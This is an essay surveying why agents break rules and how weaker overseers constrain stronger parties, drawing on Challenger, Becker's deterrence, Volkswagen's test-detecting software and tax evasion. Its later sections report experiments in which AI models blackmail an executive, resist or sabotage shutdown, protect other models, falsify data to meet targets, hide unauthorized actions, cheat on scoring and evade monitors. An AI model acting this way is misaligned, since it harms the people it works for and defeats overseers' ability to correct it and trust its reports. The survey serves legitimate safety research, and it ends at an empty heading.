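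The objection also raises a problem for oversight. An expert who breaks a rule because he knows better gives the same explanation as one who only thinks he knows better. An overseer who understands the work can often tell them apart, but this becomes harder as the capability gap between overseer and expert grows.

### How groups drift

The studies above treat a violation as one person breaking a fixed rule. In a group, the accepted meaning of the rule can also change, which Francescutti and colleagues call procedural drift. In their example, a crew drives the company truck at 60 km/h on a clear road with a limit of 50. If nobody objects and nothing goes wrong, 60 becomes the normal speed, and a new employee learns it as the way things are done.

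The sociologist Diane Vaughan gave the best-known account of such a process in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after its launch on 28 January 1986, and all seven people aboard died. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the booster rockets that rubber O-rings should have sealed. Engineers had first found damage to an O-ring after a flight in 1981. The design did not allow for any, but they studied the damage, concluded that the seal still had a margin of safety, and approved further flights. When later flights came back with more damage, the engineers judged it against what they had already accepted. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance, in which a group comes to treat departures from its own safety standards as normal.

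On the evening before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, recommended a delay because the forecast was much colder than for any earlier flight. NASA managers challenged the recommendation, and the engineers could not prove from their limited data that cold would make the seals fail. The company's managers then withdrew the recommendation. In Mascini's summary, Vaughan argues that the people involved were conforming to the culture of their organisation, in which people took a suspected danger seriously only once there was scientific proof. Vaughan therefore considers the usual explanation, that managers broke crucial safety rules under commercial pressure, completely wrong.

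If Vaughan is right, most of the people involved in the *Challenger* disaster believed they were following the rules but gradually changed what they counted as an acceptable risk, so the disaster is not an example of violation. Francescutti and colleagues nevertheless cite it as a case of procedural drift. Both descriptions can be correct, because a group can drift far from its original standard while each member obeys the current one. An inspector who looked only for disobedient individuals would have found little to report. To notice the change, someone would have had to compare the damage with the original design, which allowed none, instead of with the damage on the previous flight.

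Vaughan relied mainly on documents from before the accident, to see the decisions as the participants had seen them. Most inquiries work backwards from a disaster, which makes a warning look much clearer than it did at the time, among all the others that came to nothing. Mascini adds that researchers who study organisations with excellent safety records make the opposite mistake, crediting policies for what may have been luck. Neither approach compares organisations that drifted with similar ones that did not, so a detailed inquiry can show how normalization happens, but not how common it is or how often it ends in disaster.

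Some criticism of the *Challenger* decision doesn't depend on hindsight, however. Engineers at Morton Thiokol argued against the launch the night before, and their managers overruled them.

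## Weaker enforcers and stronger parties: theory and record

The engineers at Morton Thiokol could object to the launch but had no power to stop it. Regulators, tax inspectors and parliaments have more formal authority, but they often have to restrain someone who is richer, better informed or better armed than they are. Philosophers and economists have asked when this can work, and several attempts are well documented.

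### Obedience among equals

In *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes bases obedience to law on a rough equality of power. He argues that even the weakest person can kill the strongest, by a secret plot or by joining others who face the same danger. Since nobody is safe alone, everyone has a reason to give up some freedom if others do the same, and to accept a common power that punishes anyone who breaks the agreement. Hobbes does not trust the promise itself, because "nothing is more easily broken than a man's word". He thinks people keep agreements because they fear the consequences of breaking them.

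This gives someone whom the others can't hurt no reason to obey. Hobbes accepts that consequence in a later chapter, *Of the Kingdom of God by Nature*, where he writes that a man of irresistible power would have had no reason not to rule everyone as he saw fit. Hobbes was explaining God's authority, but his reasoning applies to any party that strong. It implies that an agreement with a much stronger party lasts only while the weaker parties together can still do it serious harm.

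David Hume, in *Of Justice*, a section of his second *Enquiry* (1751), imagines rational creatures who live among people but are so weak in body and mind that they could never resist or make anyone feel the effects of their resentment. He thinks people would be bound by humanity, but not by justice, to treat these creatures gently, and the creatures would have to give up whatever people wanted to take. *Hume on Resentment*, a commentary on the passage, concludes that for Hume true society exists only among rough equals. If people were the weaker creatures, they would have no way left to enforce rules and would depend entirely on the stronger party's kindness. If the stronger party were an AI system, they would depend on the goals that training had given it.

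Hume's own examples suggest that the weak can't rely on the kindness of the strong. He says that Europeans thought themselves so superior to the people they called Indians that they abandoned humanity as well as justice in their treatment of them. He also says that men in many nations reduced women to something like slavery and could have kept them there by force if the men had stayed united, but that women were commonly able to "break the confederacy" by charm and persuasion, and so won a share of men's rights. His history is doubtful and his tone condescending, but weaker people can sometimes divide a stronger party that consists of many individuals. Whether that would help against AI depends partly on whether AI systems would side with one another.

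The two philosophers' arguments concern only fear of the consequences, which gives a much stronger party little reason to obey. Neither philosopher shows that such a party will behave badly, and people sometimes keep promises to someone who could never punish them for breaking one.

### When a penalty deters

The economist Gary Becker turned that fear into a calculation. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay first published in 1968, assumes that a person commits an offence if he expects more from it than from other uses of his time and resources. In the simplest version, where he cares only about the average result, he complies when

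p × F > G,

where p is the chance of detection, F is the penalty and G is the gain from the offence. The robot in the off-switch game has a different reason to obey, since it defers in order to learn whether its plan is good.

Suppose an agent gains 10 by breaking a rule and the penalty is 100. If the chance of detection is 20%, the expected penalty is 20, so the agent complies. If the chance falls to 5%, the expected penalty is 5, so the agent breaks the rule, although the rule and the penalty have not changed. The agent's behaviour changes when the chance of detection drops below 10%, because the expected penalty is then smaller than the gain.

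Greater ability can affect every part of this calculation. An agent that is better at hiding what it did lowers p. One that can do more with what it takes raises G, as a skilled trader would profit more than a novice from a stolen company report. An agent that is caught may still escape punishment by moving its assets, hiring better lawyers or threatening the enforcer. The condition therefore needs another factor, q, the chance that the enforcer can impose the penalty on an agent it has detected. The agent then complies when p × q × F > G.

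| Change in the agent | Chance of detection (p) | Chance of imposing the penalty (q) | Expected penalty if F is 100 | Gain (G) | Does it comply? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 100% | 20 | 10 | Yes |
| Hides better | 5% | 100% | 5 | 10 | No |
| Gains more from the offence | 20% | 100% | 20 | 25 | No |
| Resists punishment | 20% | 40% | 8 | 10 | No |
| Improves twofold in each respect | 10% | 50% | 5 | 20 | No |

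In the last row, the effects of three fairly modest improvements multiply, so the penalty needed to deter the agent rises from just over 50 to just over 400.

A penalty can't exceed what the agent has to lose, and it isn't obvious what an AI system has to lose. In *From Slaves to Synths*, the legal scholar Simon Chesterman (2026) warns against making an AI system legally liable for the damage it does, because a system that owns nothing can't pay. For now he would keep liability with the people who build and use AI, and require financial security against possible harm. He also observes that licensing, liability and sanctions all presume that the state can compel obedience. A superintelligence might predict and neutralise attempts to compel it, or manipulate people into giving way.

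Chesterman's proposal applies the deterrence condition to companies, which do have assets to lose. This is an improvement, since a developer that has to pay for harm will spend more on preventing it. But the company must then control its own system, which it can do only if its safeguards work, however large the penalty.

### What deters people

In Becker's formula, doubling the chance of detection has the same effect as doubling the penalty. Becker noted that people with judicial experience generally thought the chance of conviction mattered more, and that no prominent theory explained why. Later research supports their view. In *Deterrence*, a review of this research, the American criminologist Nagin concludes that the certainty of being caught deters crime more effectively than the severity of the punishment.

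Sharp increases in punishment have had mixed effects on crime. Project Exile in Richmond, Virginia, exposed felons who committed gun crimes to much longer federal sentences, but had no apparent effect on gun homicides. In Florida, offenders face the harsher adult courts from their eighteenth birthday, but researchers found no clear drop in offending at that age. Under California's "three strikes" law, by contrast, people with two strikes, who faced 25 years or more for a third, had arrest rates about 20% lower than comparable people with one. But imprisoning people for that long probably cost far more than the crimes it prevented would have.

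More policing has had clearer effects. In a randomised experiment, some high-crime places got roughly twice as many patrols as others, and calls to the police about crime there fell by 6% to 13%. The certainty of being caught still needs to come with an unpleasant consequence. In another randomised trial, people who owed court fines were much more likely to pay when they faced imminent jail time, even a short stay.

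If AI systems respond to penalties as people do, a weaker overseer would find it harder to deter them. Legislators can make a penalty more severe by passing a law, but a more capable agent can directly reduce its chance of being detected. AI systems may not respond as people do, though. People tend to discount punishments that seem remote, while a system that followed Becker's formula would give a severe penalty its full weight.

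The effect of policing also depends on the type of offence. In September 1944, German soldiers occupying Denmark arrested the entire Danish police force. Street robbery rose sharply, but fraud changed less. Nagin thinks the police prevent crime mainly as sentinels, whose presence discourages people from offending. A sentinel on a street corner may discourage a robber but can't see a bookkeeper falsify an account. Much of the harm an AI agent could do with a computer would resemble fraud more than robbery, and a human sentinel would need to understand the agent's work to recognise the harm.

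#### Obeying an authority because it seems legitimate

In *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), the psychologist Tom Tyler argued that people comply largely because they think an authority is legitimate, or entitled to their obedience, and that they judge this mainly by whether it treats people fairly. He interviewed 1,575 Chicago residents by telephone, and 804 of them again a year later. Those who saw the police and courts as more legitimate reported breaking fewer everyday laws, such as those against speeding and littering, even after he allowed for how likely they thought they were to be caught.

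If Tyler is right, a weak enforcer could gain a good deal from treating people fairly. But the link between legitimacy and obedience may have another cause. Someone brought up to respect the police, for instance, may be more likely both to think them fair and to obey the law. Nagin and Telep (2020), in *Procedural justice and legal compliance*, found a lack of evidence that policies that make the police treat people more fairly change how legitimate people think the police are, and so increase compliance. *The limits of procedural justice* reaches much the same conclusion about three decades of research. It adds that any tactic that does increase compliance still needs moral and legal scrutiny.

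Tyler's interviews can't show whether an AI model would obey an authority it classed as legitimate. Developers might train a model to do so, but they would then have to test whether it followed the rule.

### Agents who know more than the people they work for

In economics, the principal-agent problem is the difficulty of getting someone who acts for you, and knows more than you, to act in your interest. For example, a patient can't easily check a surgeon's judgement, and a shareholder can't watch everything a manager does. Alfonseca and colleagues describe Bostrom's control problem as a principal-agent problem, with humanity as the principal and the superintelligence as the agent. The usual solution to principal-agent problems is a contract that makes the agent better off when the principal is.

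Suppose a firm hires a salesman to win one contract worth $40,000. He has an 80% chance of winning it if he works hard and a 50% chance if he doesn't. Hard work costs him the equivalent of $3,000 in time and trouble. The firm can't see how hard he works, so it pays him a bonus only if he wins. Hard work raises his chance of the bonus by 30 percentage points, so the bonus must be at least $10,000 to make the effort worthwhile. With a $10,000 bonus, he receives $8,000 on average for effort that costs him $3,000. The extra $5,000 is an agency rent, which he gets because the firm can't observe his work. The firm still gains, since it keeps $24,000 on average, compared with $20,000 if it offered no bonus and he didn't work hard.

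In this example, a more capable agent costs the principal less. If the salesman becomes more skilled, so that hard work gives him a 90% chance, the firm needs to offer a bonus of only $7,500, because effort now makes more difference to the result. His rent falls from $5,000 to $3,750, and the firm keeps $29,250.

In *What failure looks like* (2019), Christiano argued that people might gradually lose control to AI systems that pursue measurable targets instead of what people care about. The economist Robin Hanson replied in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (2019), drawing on research on principal-agent problems. He said agents do keep rents when principals can't observe their work, but the research does not show principals' losses growing without bound as agents get smarter. He therefore thought it didn't support predictions that smarter agents would cause a catastrophe.

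Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson examined the same literature in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* (2020) and found its models of limited use for this case. The models rarely include a principal who is less capable than the agent and unaware of some of the things it can do. Most assume that someone will enforce the contract and that the agent works for pay. Small changes in the assumptions can also change the results a lot.

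The firm's bonus can fail if the salesman gains an option that the firm doesn't know about. Suppose he becomes skilled enough to forge a signed contract, at no cost to himself, with a 90% chance that the firm will pay the bonus before it notices. Forgery is worth $6,750 to him on average, while honest work is worth $3,750 after the cost of his effort, so he forges the contract and the firm pays for nothing. The bonus was well designed for the two choices the firm knew about. If the firm had known that he could forge a contract, it could have checked the signature with the customer.

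Hanson is right that the literature contains no general result of the kind his opponents would need. But most of its models leave out the conditions that might produce one, so the lack of such a result isn't much reassurance. The record of real enforcers is better evidence, because they often face parties with options the enforcers haven't thought of.

### Volkswagen's emissions software

Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States with software that could recognise an official emissions test. According to a September 2015 notice from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), the software used the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. When these matched the laboratory procedure, the emission controls worked fully. On the road, the software made them less effective, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted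 amount of nitrogen oxides. The notice covered about 482,000 cars, and Volkswagen later said about 11 million worldwide had such software.

Regulators would not have exposed the deception by repeating the laboratory test, however carefully they did it. Hospital staff cause a milder form of the same problem when they clean their hands more often in front of an observer. A car's software can behave differently during an inspection without being intelligent, as long as the inspection differs from ordinary use in ways the software can measure. An AI model that can tell when it is being tested, an ability called evaluation awareness, could have the same opportunity.

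The evidence came from road tests, which the software could not recognise as tests. For a study published in 2014 by the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, engineers at West Virginia University fitted portable emissions equipment to three diesel cars and drove them on ordinary roads. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the limit for nitrogen oxides, and another emitted 5 to 20 times. The third car, from another manufacturer, was generally within the limit. Both Volkswagens met the standard when the engineers tested them in a laboratory.

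Volkswagen blamed technical problems for more than a year and recalled the cars for a software update, but California's regulator tested them again and still found high emissions. The company admitted the deception only when the EPA and California's regulator would not approve its 2016 diesel models without an adequate explanation of the results. Regulators who know less than a company can still use this kind of pressure. The two agencies didn't have to find the relevant code, because they could withhold an approval that Volkswagen needed.

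In 2017, Volkswagen agreed to pay $4.3 billion in US criminal and civil penalties, in addition to a settlement of up to $14.7 billion the year before. The deception probably wouldn't have seemed worthwhile to anyone who expected to be caught and punished on that scale. The people responsible may have thought detection unlikely, and the cars had been on sale for about seven years before the EPA's notice. They may also have expected a much smaller penalty. Because regulators eventually caught Volkswagen, this case can't show how often such deceptions remain hidden.

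### Banks that set their own risk weights

Banks must fund part of their lending with capital, mostly their owners' money, so that the owners bear losses before depositors do. The amount depends on each loan's risk weight. If the requirement is 8%, a €100 million loan with a weight of 100% needs €8 million of capital, and one with a weight of 50% needs €4 million. German banks originally used standard weights. From 2007, the international rules known as Basel II let them calculate weights with their own risk models once the supervisor had approved the models. A bank knows its borrowers better than a supervisor does, so its estimates could be more accurate. But a bank that underestimates its risks needs less capital.

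Markus Behn, Rainer Haselmann and Vikrant Vig studied the effects in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (2016), using German data on individual loans. Banks moved their loans to the new system in stages, so the researchers could compare loans under the banks' own models with loans still under the standard weights. The models underestimated default rates by 0.5 to 1 percentage point. Loans made under the new system had lower risk weights than other loans but defaulted more often.

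Honest mistakes could explain some of this, since the financial crisis followed soon after the change and made most forecasts look optimistic. However, the banks charged higher interest on the loans they made under the new system. This suggests they knew these loans were riskier, even though the models they used for the regulator gave the loans lower risk weights. The supervisor's approval of the models did not prevent the underestimates.

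In 2017, the Basel Committee, which agrees these international rules, set a floor on a bank's total risk-weighted assets, the figure that determines its capital requirement. The total may not fall below 72.5% of what the standard weights would give. This can require too much capital from a bank whose loans are safe, but a supervisor can apply the floor without understanding the bank's model. In terms of the deterrence condition, the floor limits the gain from misreporting, which helps when detection is difficult. Arbital's advice to list what an agent may do and forbid the rest has a similar drawback and advantage.

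### Tax evasion that random audits miss

Tax authorities use random audits to estimate how much evasion there is, which works only if the auditors can find it. *Tax Evasion at the Top of the Income Distribution* (John Guyton, Patrick Langetieg and colleagues, 2021) compared random audits by the US Internal Revenue Service with data from its other enforcement work, including information about offshore accounts. The random audits had missed most evasion through these accounts and through pass-through businesses, whose profits are taxed as their owners' income. Both kinds of evasion are important among the richest taxpayers.

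After correcting for what the audits missed, Guyton and colleagues estimated that people in the bottom half of the income distribution fail to report about 7% of their true income, while the top 1% fail to report more than 20%. About 6 percentage points of the top 1%'s figure come from sophisticated evasion that random audits don't detect. These 6 points are the least certain part of the estimate because they depend on assumptions about hidden income, and other economists dispute how much unreported income belongs to the rich. The finding that auditors missed known offshore accounts doesn't depend on those assumptions.

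Guyton and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which a taxpayer can pay a fixed cost to hide income better, for example by hiring advisers and setting up companies abroad. This is worthwhile for people with a lot to hide and a fairly high chance of being audited. Raising the audit rate can therefore lead some rich taxpayers to move to the nearest unblocked strategy, hiding their income better instead of reporting it. If the authority judges its success by what its audits find, it may wrongly conclude that evasion has fallen.

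Evasion is much rarer where someone else reports the income. For the tax years 2014 to 2016, the IRS estimated that taxpayers misreported only 1% of wages and salaries, which employers report to it and withhold tax from. For income with little or no such reporting, the figure was 55%. The two groups of taxpayers differ in other ways, so reporting may not explain the whole gap. But an inspector who has the employer's figures can catch a false return by comparing two numbers, even if the taxpayer has a far better accountant. This works only if the employer is independent of the worker, because the two could otherwise agree to report the same false figure or to use unreported cash.

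### How Parliament bound the English Crown

In the seventeenth century, English kings commanded the army and appointed the judges, and their creditors had little protection. Kings sometimes forced wealthy subjects to lend them money, and in 1672 Charles II suspended repayments to his bankers. In *Constitutions and Commitment* (1989), the economist Douglass North and the political scientist Barry Weingast argue that a king who could change the rules whenever he liked couldn't make a believable promise to repay a loan, so he found it hard to borrow even when he meant to pay.

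The Glorious Revolution of 1688 replaced James II with William III and Mary II. Afterwards the Crown needed Parliament's consent to raise taxes and could no longer suspend laws on its own authority. Parliament gained more control over spending, and a 1701 law barred monarchs from dismissing judges at will. North and Weingast report that lenders responded quickly. The government's debt grew from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697, and the interest rate it paid fell from 14% in the early 1690s to 3% in the 1730s.

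Later historians have questioned the claim about interest rates. Nathan Sussman and Yishay Yafeh found that the cost of government borrowing stayed high and unstable for decades after 1688 and moved with wars. Gregory Clark looked at returns on private land and other assets and found no sign that the revolution had made property more secure. Other causes may explain much of a fall that took more than forty years. But these criticisms concern the economic benefits. The limits on the Crown lasted, and no later monarch ruled without Parliament.

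North and Weingast give two main reasons why the constraints held. The Crown needed money, above all for William's war with France, and depended on Parliament to approve taxes. Parliament could also credibly threaten to remove a monarch, because its supporters had deposed two kings in forty years. Many of its members owned land or traded, so they had a personal interest in keeping the Crown within its limits. Independent courts and the Crown's remaining powers made it harder for Parliament to abuse its position.

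Parliament's supporters had not been strong enough alone. A group of leading politicians invited William to intervene, and he landed with a largely Dutch army. Many of James's officers then deserted him. The weaker party found allies, as Hobbes said it could, and the stronger one split, as in Hume's example. After that, the Crown was not overwhelmingly more powerful than those who constrained it, and it had never been more intelligent. The case shows that people can bind a ruler who has more force than any one of them if they can act together and he still needs something from them. An AI system that depends on people for electricity and computer chips would be in a similar position until it could get both without anyone's consent.

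## Experiments on whether AI models follow rules they can state

Parliament could only limit what a king did, but AI developers can also try to change a model's goals, because training shapes how the model chooses its actions. Since 2025, several groups have tested whether models follow rules they can state, and how much difference an explicit order makes.

### How training puts a rule into a model

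A language model first learns to predict text, which teaches it a lot about rules but doesn't make it follow them. Developers then train it on scored answers, adjusting its internal numbers so that answers similar to the high-scoring ones become more likely. The written rule guides the scoring, but the model learns whatever pattern earned high scores.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sets out its principles in a document it calls a constitution. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) describes the original method for training a model to follow such principles. The model answers a request, criticises its answer against a principle and rewrites it. The developers then train the model on the rewritten answers. Next, a model picks the answer from each pair that better fits the principles, and the developers use these choices to score answers in a further round of training.

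Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, contains a few absolute prohibitions, but much more of it gives reasons. A model that has learned why a rule exists should be better at applying it to cases the rule doesn't mention. The cleaning robot whose owner forbade it to break white vases failed to do this. The constitution also calls for "behaving consistently, whether or not you think you're being tested or observed" (quoted in Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026, *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*), which matters for every experiment below.

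"Deliberative Alignment" (Guan, Joglekar and colleagues, 2024) describes a method OpenAI uses to train models that write out their reasoning (a chain of thought) before they answer. A model first receives requests together with the relevant safety rules, and reasons about how the rules apply. A second model, which also has the rules, filters out poor responses. The developers then remove the rules from the requests and train the model on the remaining examples, so that it learns to recall the rules and reason from them without being shown them. Finally, a judge model with access to the rules scores its answers.

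Training a model in this way almost guarantees that it can state its rules. However, the training covers a limited range of cases, and following a rule in a conversation may be easier than following it halfway through a long task.

### Prohibitions in the blackmail test

In 2025, Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* reported how 16 models from several developers behaved in a fictional company. Each model played an email assistant with a goal such as serving American interests. The assistant could learn from the company's emails that an executive was having an affair and planned to replace it that day with a system that had the opposite goals. The researchers ran the scenario 100 times with each model and counted how often it tried to blackmail the executive. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 in 80% and GPT-4o in 15%. When the researchers removed both the threat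 of replacement and the conflict over goals, they saw no blackmail attempts.

Nobody had told the models to blackmail anyone, and they often acknowledged the ethical objection in their written reasoning before going ahead. The researchers also tried explicit prohibitions, including orders not to jeopardise human safety or disclose confidential information. According to PYMNTS's *Agentic AI Systems Can Misbehave if Cornered, Anthropic Says*, these orders made the misbehaviour less common but did not stop it. The reduction suggests that the models took the orders into account.

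The main objection is that the researchers closed off every way to protect the model's goal except blackmail. The emails in the experiment implied that colleagues had already failed to change the executive's mind, that the board was out of reach, and that his likely successors agreed with him. The rates are therefore weak evidence of how often a model would blackmail someone in an ordinary office. Anthropic accepts this and said it knew of no such case in real use. But a model could always have complied by doing nothing and letting its goal fail, so the artificial setting doesn't excuse the blackmail.

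Later training removed this failure from Anthropic's own models. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has blackmailed anyone in the test. One successful method was to train a model on a small set of conversations in which it advised a user about an ethical dilemma. Anthropic found that this alone reduced the rate of misbehaviour to zero, although the conversations involved no email accounts or other tools. This is good evidence that a model can apply a principle learned in one setting to a quite different one.

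However, a perfect score on a well-known test may not carry over to new situations. In 2026 Lynch and colleagues ran 12 models 20 times each through a scenario in which a fictional AI laboratory had approved an experiment the model objected to. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 runs and hid what it had done in 11 of them. Kimi K2.6 hid an unauthorised action once, and the other ten models never did. But many of those ten blocked or changed the work without permission and then told the team. Claude Opus 4.6, one of the models with a perfect score on the blackmail test, did this in 13 runs, and Opus 4.7 did it in two.

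Lynch and colleagues developed the scenario by looking for failures, especially in Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, so we can't use these rates to rank the models. They do show why the type of violation matters, since an overseer can reverse an unauthorised change that the model reports but may never learn of one that it hides.

### Instructions to allow a shutdown

Palisade Research, an organisation that studies dangerous AI capabilities, tested a simpler order in May 2025. It gave models a series of basic maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut down the computer. In one version, it also asked them to allow themselves to be shut down. The Irish Times' *AI ‘ignored shutdown instructions’ researchers say* reports the results for 100 runs of each version. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown 79 times without the request and 7 times with it.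 With the request, OpenAI's Codex-mini resisted 12 times and o4-mini once, while the Claude, Gemini and Grok models complied. Without it, Claude 3.7 Sonnet resisted 3 times and Gemini 2.5 Pro 9 times.

One sentence therefore prevented about nine in ten of o3's violations. The remaining seven violations are a problem for anyone relying on such a sentence, because o3 had the order in its prompt and only had to carry on. Palisade suspected that the cause was training on maths and programming problems, which may reward a model more for getting past obstacles than for following instructions exactly.

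Schlatter and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment for Palisade with 13 models. Thorstad (2026) summarises the results in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. Without an instruction to comply, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. With the instruction, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted in 67% of runs when it was also told to allow the shutdown even if this interrupted its task. Its rate dropped to 2% when the instruction took priority over "literally any other instruction".

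In *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity*, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025) of Google DeepMind argue for a less alarming explanation, that the models were told both to finish the problems and to accept the shutdown, and it was unclear which took priority. They ran a similar test on Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times for each wording of the instructions and counted anything except immediate compliance as a failure. The model complied immediately in 7% of runs with no instruction about shutdown, in 84% when told to allow it, and in 100% when told that the shutdown took precedence over everything else.

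Two further results support their explanation. Compliance stayed at 100% when the instructions warned that a newer model would replace Gemini after the shutdown, which is when a drive to survive should have been most visible. All three models they tested also complied in every run when the shutdown came after the maths was finished. With no failures in 1,000 runs, the true failure rate in that setting is probably below 0.3%.

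Commenters on the post doubted that the original instructions were so unclear. One compared the test to a maths quiz in which the candidate must let go of his pen if someone comes to take it, an instruction that few people would resist by hiding the pen. A member of the DeepMind team replied that an escape room was a better comparison. If a voice announces that picking up the key will end the game early, a player may well think the announcement is part of the puzzle. Gemini's reasoning supports this reading. In 89% of the cases where the model had been warned to expect a shutdown and still didn't comply at once, its reasoning raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the challenge.

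If a model can't tell which order takes priority, its failure is closer to an error than a violation. Such confusion probably explains much of the resistance in these tests, but it is a less convincing explanation for Grok 4, which kept resisting after the researchers told it to put the shutdown before its task. Thorstad points out that Grok 4 was the only one of the 13 models with a serious problem once the instructions were clear, that the task was harmless, and that philosophers of science warn against drawing broad conclusions from a single study. He thinks the results for the other 12 might even count as evidence against widespread resistance.

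Another critic of the DeepMind explanation argued that explicit instructions can prevent only the kinds of resistance that people have already thought of. Rajamanoharan and Nanda agree that their wording is not a general fix. This is the nearest unblocked strategy problem, with instructions in place of penalties. An overseer also needs the machine to stop whether the model is resisting to protect itself or only to finish its maths.

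Pressure to finish a task may not explain every case. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) reports experiments at Berkeley and Santa Cruz in which Gemini 3 Flash disabled another model's shutdown in 99.7% of trials when the two had previously worked well together. Google DeepMind researchers had found that scheming to avoid shutdown almost disappeared when prompts did not stress the importance of the model's goal. But Song, one of the experimenters, told Fortune that her team's prompts did not stress the importance of a goal.

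### Rules that stand in the way of a target

Most rules at work are less dramatic than an order to shut down, and people usually break them to meet a target. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) tests models in 40 scenarios where breaking a rule would help them meet a target. In one, a model recruits patients for a clinical trial and is told to invite only those who meet the medical criteria. The user wants at least 50 invitations a day, but only 30 patients qualify. The model MiniMax-M2.7 decided without evidence that 25 other patients' results must be data-entry errors, and changed them instead of reporting the shortfall.

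Each scenario has two versions. One orders the model to reach the target, and the other only makes clear that a good result depends on reaching it. In a revised edition of the study, Li and colleagues ran both versions once with each of 12 recent models, and a panel of other AI models judged whether the model had deliberately broken a constraint. The panel found violations in 0% of runs for Claude Opus 4.7, 21.2% for GPT-5.5, 43.8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 62.8% for Grok 4.20. Most models broke constraints in at least a quarter of their runs. Models were somewhat more likely to break a constraint under orders, but in 30 cases a model kept the rule under orders and broke it under the softer pressure.

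Li and colleagues then gave each model the record of its own violations and asked it to judge them. The 11 models that had committed violations judged 247 of the 298 (about 83%) to be unethical. Grok 4.20 judged 46 of its 49 unethical. So in most of these cases, the model could recognise that the action was wrong when it only had to judge it.

That doesn't prove it recognised the wrong while acting. A judge sees the whole record and has instructions to look for misconduct, while a model in the middle of a task is looking for the next step. No human checked the judges' scores, although at least three of the four judges agreed in 96.5% of cases. Small changes of setting also made a large difference. Models manipulated data in 66.7% of runs when preparing a journal article, but in only 4.5% when preparing a grant application with nearly the same task. Li and colleagues therefore describe their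 benchmark as a stress test, not an estimate of how often models misbehave in use.

*Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to showing what a model knew when it broke a rule. The researchers created seven fictional organisations with staff directories, internal documents and chat messages, and 97 tasks that no model could finish without breaking a rule. In some tasks, finishing meant making a payment that lacked an approval or deleting records needed for a court case. A model could comply by doing part of the job and reporting why it had stopped. The researchers used code to check whether the forbidden change had happened, so the count of violations doesn't depend on an AI judge's opinion.

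They varied the rule's location and the pressure to finish across 12 models and almost 14,000 runs. The rule appeared either in the user's instructions or in an internal document that the task pointed to. Each model did every task both with and without pressure. In the runs with pressure, the instructions told the model not to leave the job undone, and the software sent it back to work up to six times if it stopped.

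| Where the rule appeared | Violations without pressure to finish | Violations under pressure to finish |
|---|---|---|
| The user's instructions | 4.7% | 8.5% |
| An internal document | 32.2% | 43.6% |

The models had almost always read the document. In 98.3% of the violations under pressure, the rule had appeared on screen before the model first used a work tool. In 87 of a sample of 98 of these violations, the model had written the rule in its reasoning. One model noted a condition that its case did not meet, then released a research payment that had only one of the two required signatures. These runs meet the test for a violation set out at the start, because the model could state the rule, in many cases saw that it applied, and broke it when it could have stopped.

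Where a rule came from mattered more than whether the model knew it. For example, with no pressure to finish, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b broke 12.9% of rules when the user stated them and 64.9% of the same rules when they appeared in a document. In the sample that the researchers examined closely, models most often justified a violation by citing the user's goal, even though the user had no authority to lift the rule. Training to be helpful seems to have made them put the user's request above the organisation's procedures.

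Even without an order not to leave the job unfinished, nearly a third of the runs with a rule in a document ended in a violation, so a conflict between that order and the rule can't explain all the violations. The results still call for caution because Lee and colleagues used only open models and one software framework, and the models differed widely. Under pressure, GLM 5.3 broke 1% of the rules in documents and gpt-oss-120b broke 89.7%. In the sample of violations, the models that broke rules most often also tended to disclose it least, so an overseer who read only their final reports would have missed many violations.

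### Cheating on the score

Reward hacking means getting a high score on a task in a way its designers did not intend. Early examples were errors. For instance, a program trained on a boat-racing game had no concept of what people meant by a race, so it could not have cheated knowingly. Current models contain far more information about what people want.

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) tested whether knowing a rule helps a model follow it. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, found that o3 cheated in 0.7% of runs on one set of programming tasks and in about 30% of runs on a second set, where it could see the whole scoring program. After o3 proposed one such cheat, METR asked it ten times whether the plan fitted the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time.

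METR then added instructions to one of the tasks and ran each version 20 times. Telling o3 to solve the task as intended, or not to cheat, made almost no difference, and it still planned to cheat in most runs. It planned to cheat in 14 of 20 runs when the instructions said that scientists would rely on the work. With so few runs, the true rate could be from about 48% to 85%.

In the shutdown test, by contrast, one sentence stopped most of o3's violations. METR suggests that its scored tasks are more like the tasks developers use to train models for high scores than like the conversations in which models learn to follow instructions. A habit learned in training may then override a written instruction, in which case whether a model obeys would depend partly on what its training rewarded in similar situations.

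The models might also have treated the tasks as games in which unusual solutions were welcome, and METR thinks o3 probably recognised the story about scientists as artificial. People were paid for high scores on the same tasks, and METR knew of only one who had cheated in the way the models did. That comparison isn't quite fair, because people had simpler ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late.

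Other models cheat too. *Quickly assessing reward hacking-like behavior in LLMs*, a small replication of the METR and Palisade tests, also found that o3 cheated most, often after instructions not to, and that results changed with the wording. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) covered eight settings, some without programming, and found the behaviour in every leading model it tested, most often in Grok 4. METR warns developers against simply punishing a model whenever a monitor catches it cheating. OpenAI had found that such training can produce a model that cheats in ways the monitor misses.

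### When a model recognises a test

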